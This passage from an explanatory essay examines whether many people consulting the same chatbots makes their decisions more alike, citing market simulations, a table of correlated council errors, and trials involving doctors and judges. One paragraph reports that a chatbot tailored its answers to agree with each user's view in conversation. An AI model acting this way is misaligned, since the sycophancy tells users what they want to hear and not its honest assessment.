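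The evidence from simulations is mixed. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) had language models trade in simulated markets. Two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company, so using several suppliers may not remove the risk. But *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models took a herding test that finance professionals had taken earlier. The models relied on their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals.

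These results are compatible because they concern different causes of herding. Hansen and Lee measured whether models ignore their own evidence to copy other traders. Models that never see each other's trades could still all sell if they interpret the same public news alike. Regulators who worry about a common adviser should be more concerned with shared interpretation than with copying.

In both studies, the models made the decisions themselves. A fund manager who asks a chatbot about a bond may still have to persuade a committee, stay within risk limits or answer to a client, any of which could stop the trade.

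### Decisions were never independent

Decision-makers relied on shared sources before chatbots existed. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, executives hire the same consulting firms, and managers follow professional fashions. Chatbots should be compared with these influences, not with a world in which everyone thought alone. The Esade researchers compare the models to junior consultants who repeat what is popular.

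The example of the hundred councils shows how much this matters. The table assumes that the chatbot makes the same error for every council, but that this error is unrelated to the councils' own errors.

| Councils' own errors | Weight on the chatbot | Typical error, one council | Typical error, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | £10 million | £100 million |
| Independent | 0.2 | £8.2 million | £215 million |
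| Independent | 0.5 | £7.1 million | £500 million |
| Correlated at 0.3 | None | £10 million | £550 million |
| Correlated at 0.3 | 0.5 | £7.1 million | £570 million |

If the councils' engineers all trained on the same manual and their errors already correlate at 0.3, the chatbot makes the total only slightly worse. Above a correlation of about 0.33, it improves the total because it adds a new source of information, though this benefit would shrink if the chatbot's training data included the same manual. The chatbot's effect therefore depends mainly on what it replaces, and probably differs between a profession with one standard textbook and a group of local officials who each know their own town.

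The table also shows that the advice does less damage when people give it less weight. Business owners in Kenya did something like this when they acted on different items from the similar lists of suggestions they received over WhatsApp. Users also supply different facts, and a chatbot told about one town's flooding should give different advice from one told about another town's traffic. Supplying different facts helps less if the bias is in the model, as the Esade team's results with reworded questions suggest.

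Sycophancy can also make decisions less alike, because a chatbot that agrees with each user preserves the differences between their views. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT gave the same answer every time when asked directly, but adapted to each person's view in conversation. Tests without a real user may therefore overstate how similar the advice is in practice.

Uniform advice is sometimes desirable. Every doctor who prescribes co-trimoxazole to a patient on warfarin should get the same warning, because differing advice would harm patients. A shared source is also easier to correct, since one update can fix the advice for everyone. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and this is harder with a chatbot than with a textbook, because the chatbot's errors are spread across private conversations instead of printed where any critic can find them.

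### From similar answers to similar decisions

Most of this evidence measures what models write, and there is less on whether people who consult them make more similar decisions. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, who found that generative AI made individuals more creative but reduced the diversity of what they produced as a group. That study examined people's work, but creative work differs from a decision about a patient or a budget.

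Other studies provide related evidence but do not measure whether consulting the same models makes decisions more alike. In the Nvidia experiment, managers who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts on average, but an average can rise whether individual forecasts move closer together or further apart. Trading fell when ChatGPT was unavailable, which suggests that investors were using it. But every trade has a buyer and a seller, so one cannot tell from trading volume whether ChatGPT's users were all on the same side.

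In experiments, some doctors gave up right answers for a chatbot's wrong ones. This is indirect evidence that doctors who receive the same wrong answer would sometimes make the same mistake. How often this happens in ordinary practice depends on how many doctors consult the same model about the same kind of case, and how many check its answers.

Researchers could learn more from past trials of AI tools. In Pakistan, for example, they could test whether judges who received JudgeGPT ruled more alike in similar cases than judges who did not. They would also need to check whether those rulings were right. Courts are supposed to treat similar cases alike, so if judges had previously given very different sentences for the same offence, more agreement could be an improvement, unless the chatbot had led them all to the same misreading of the law.
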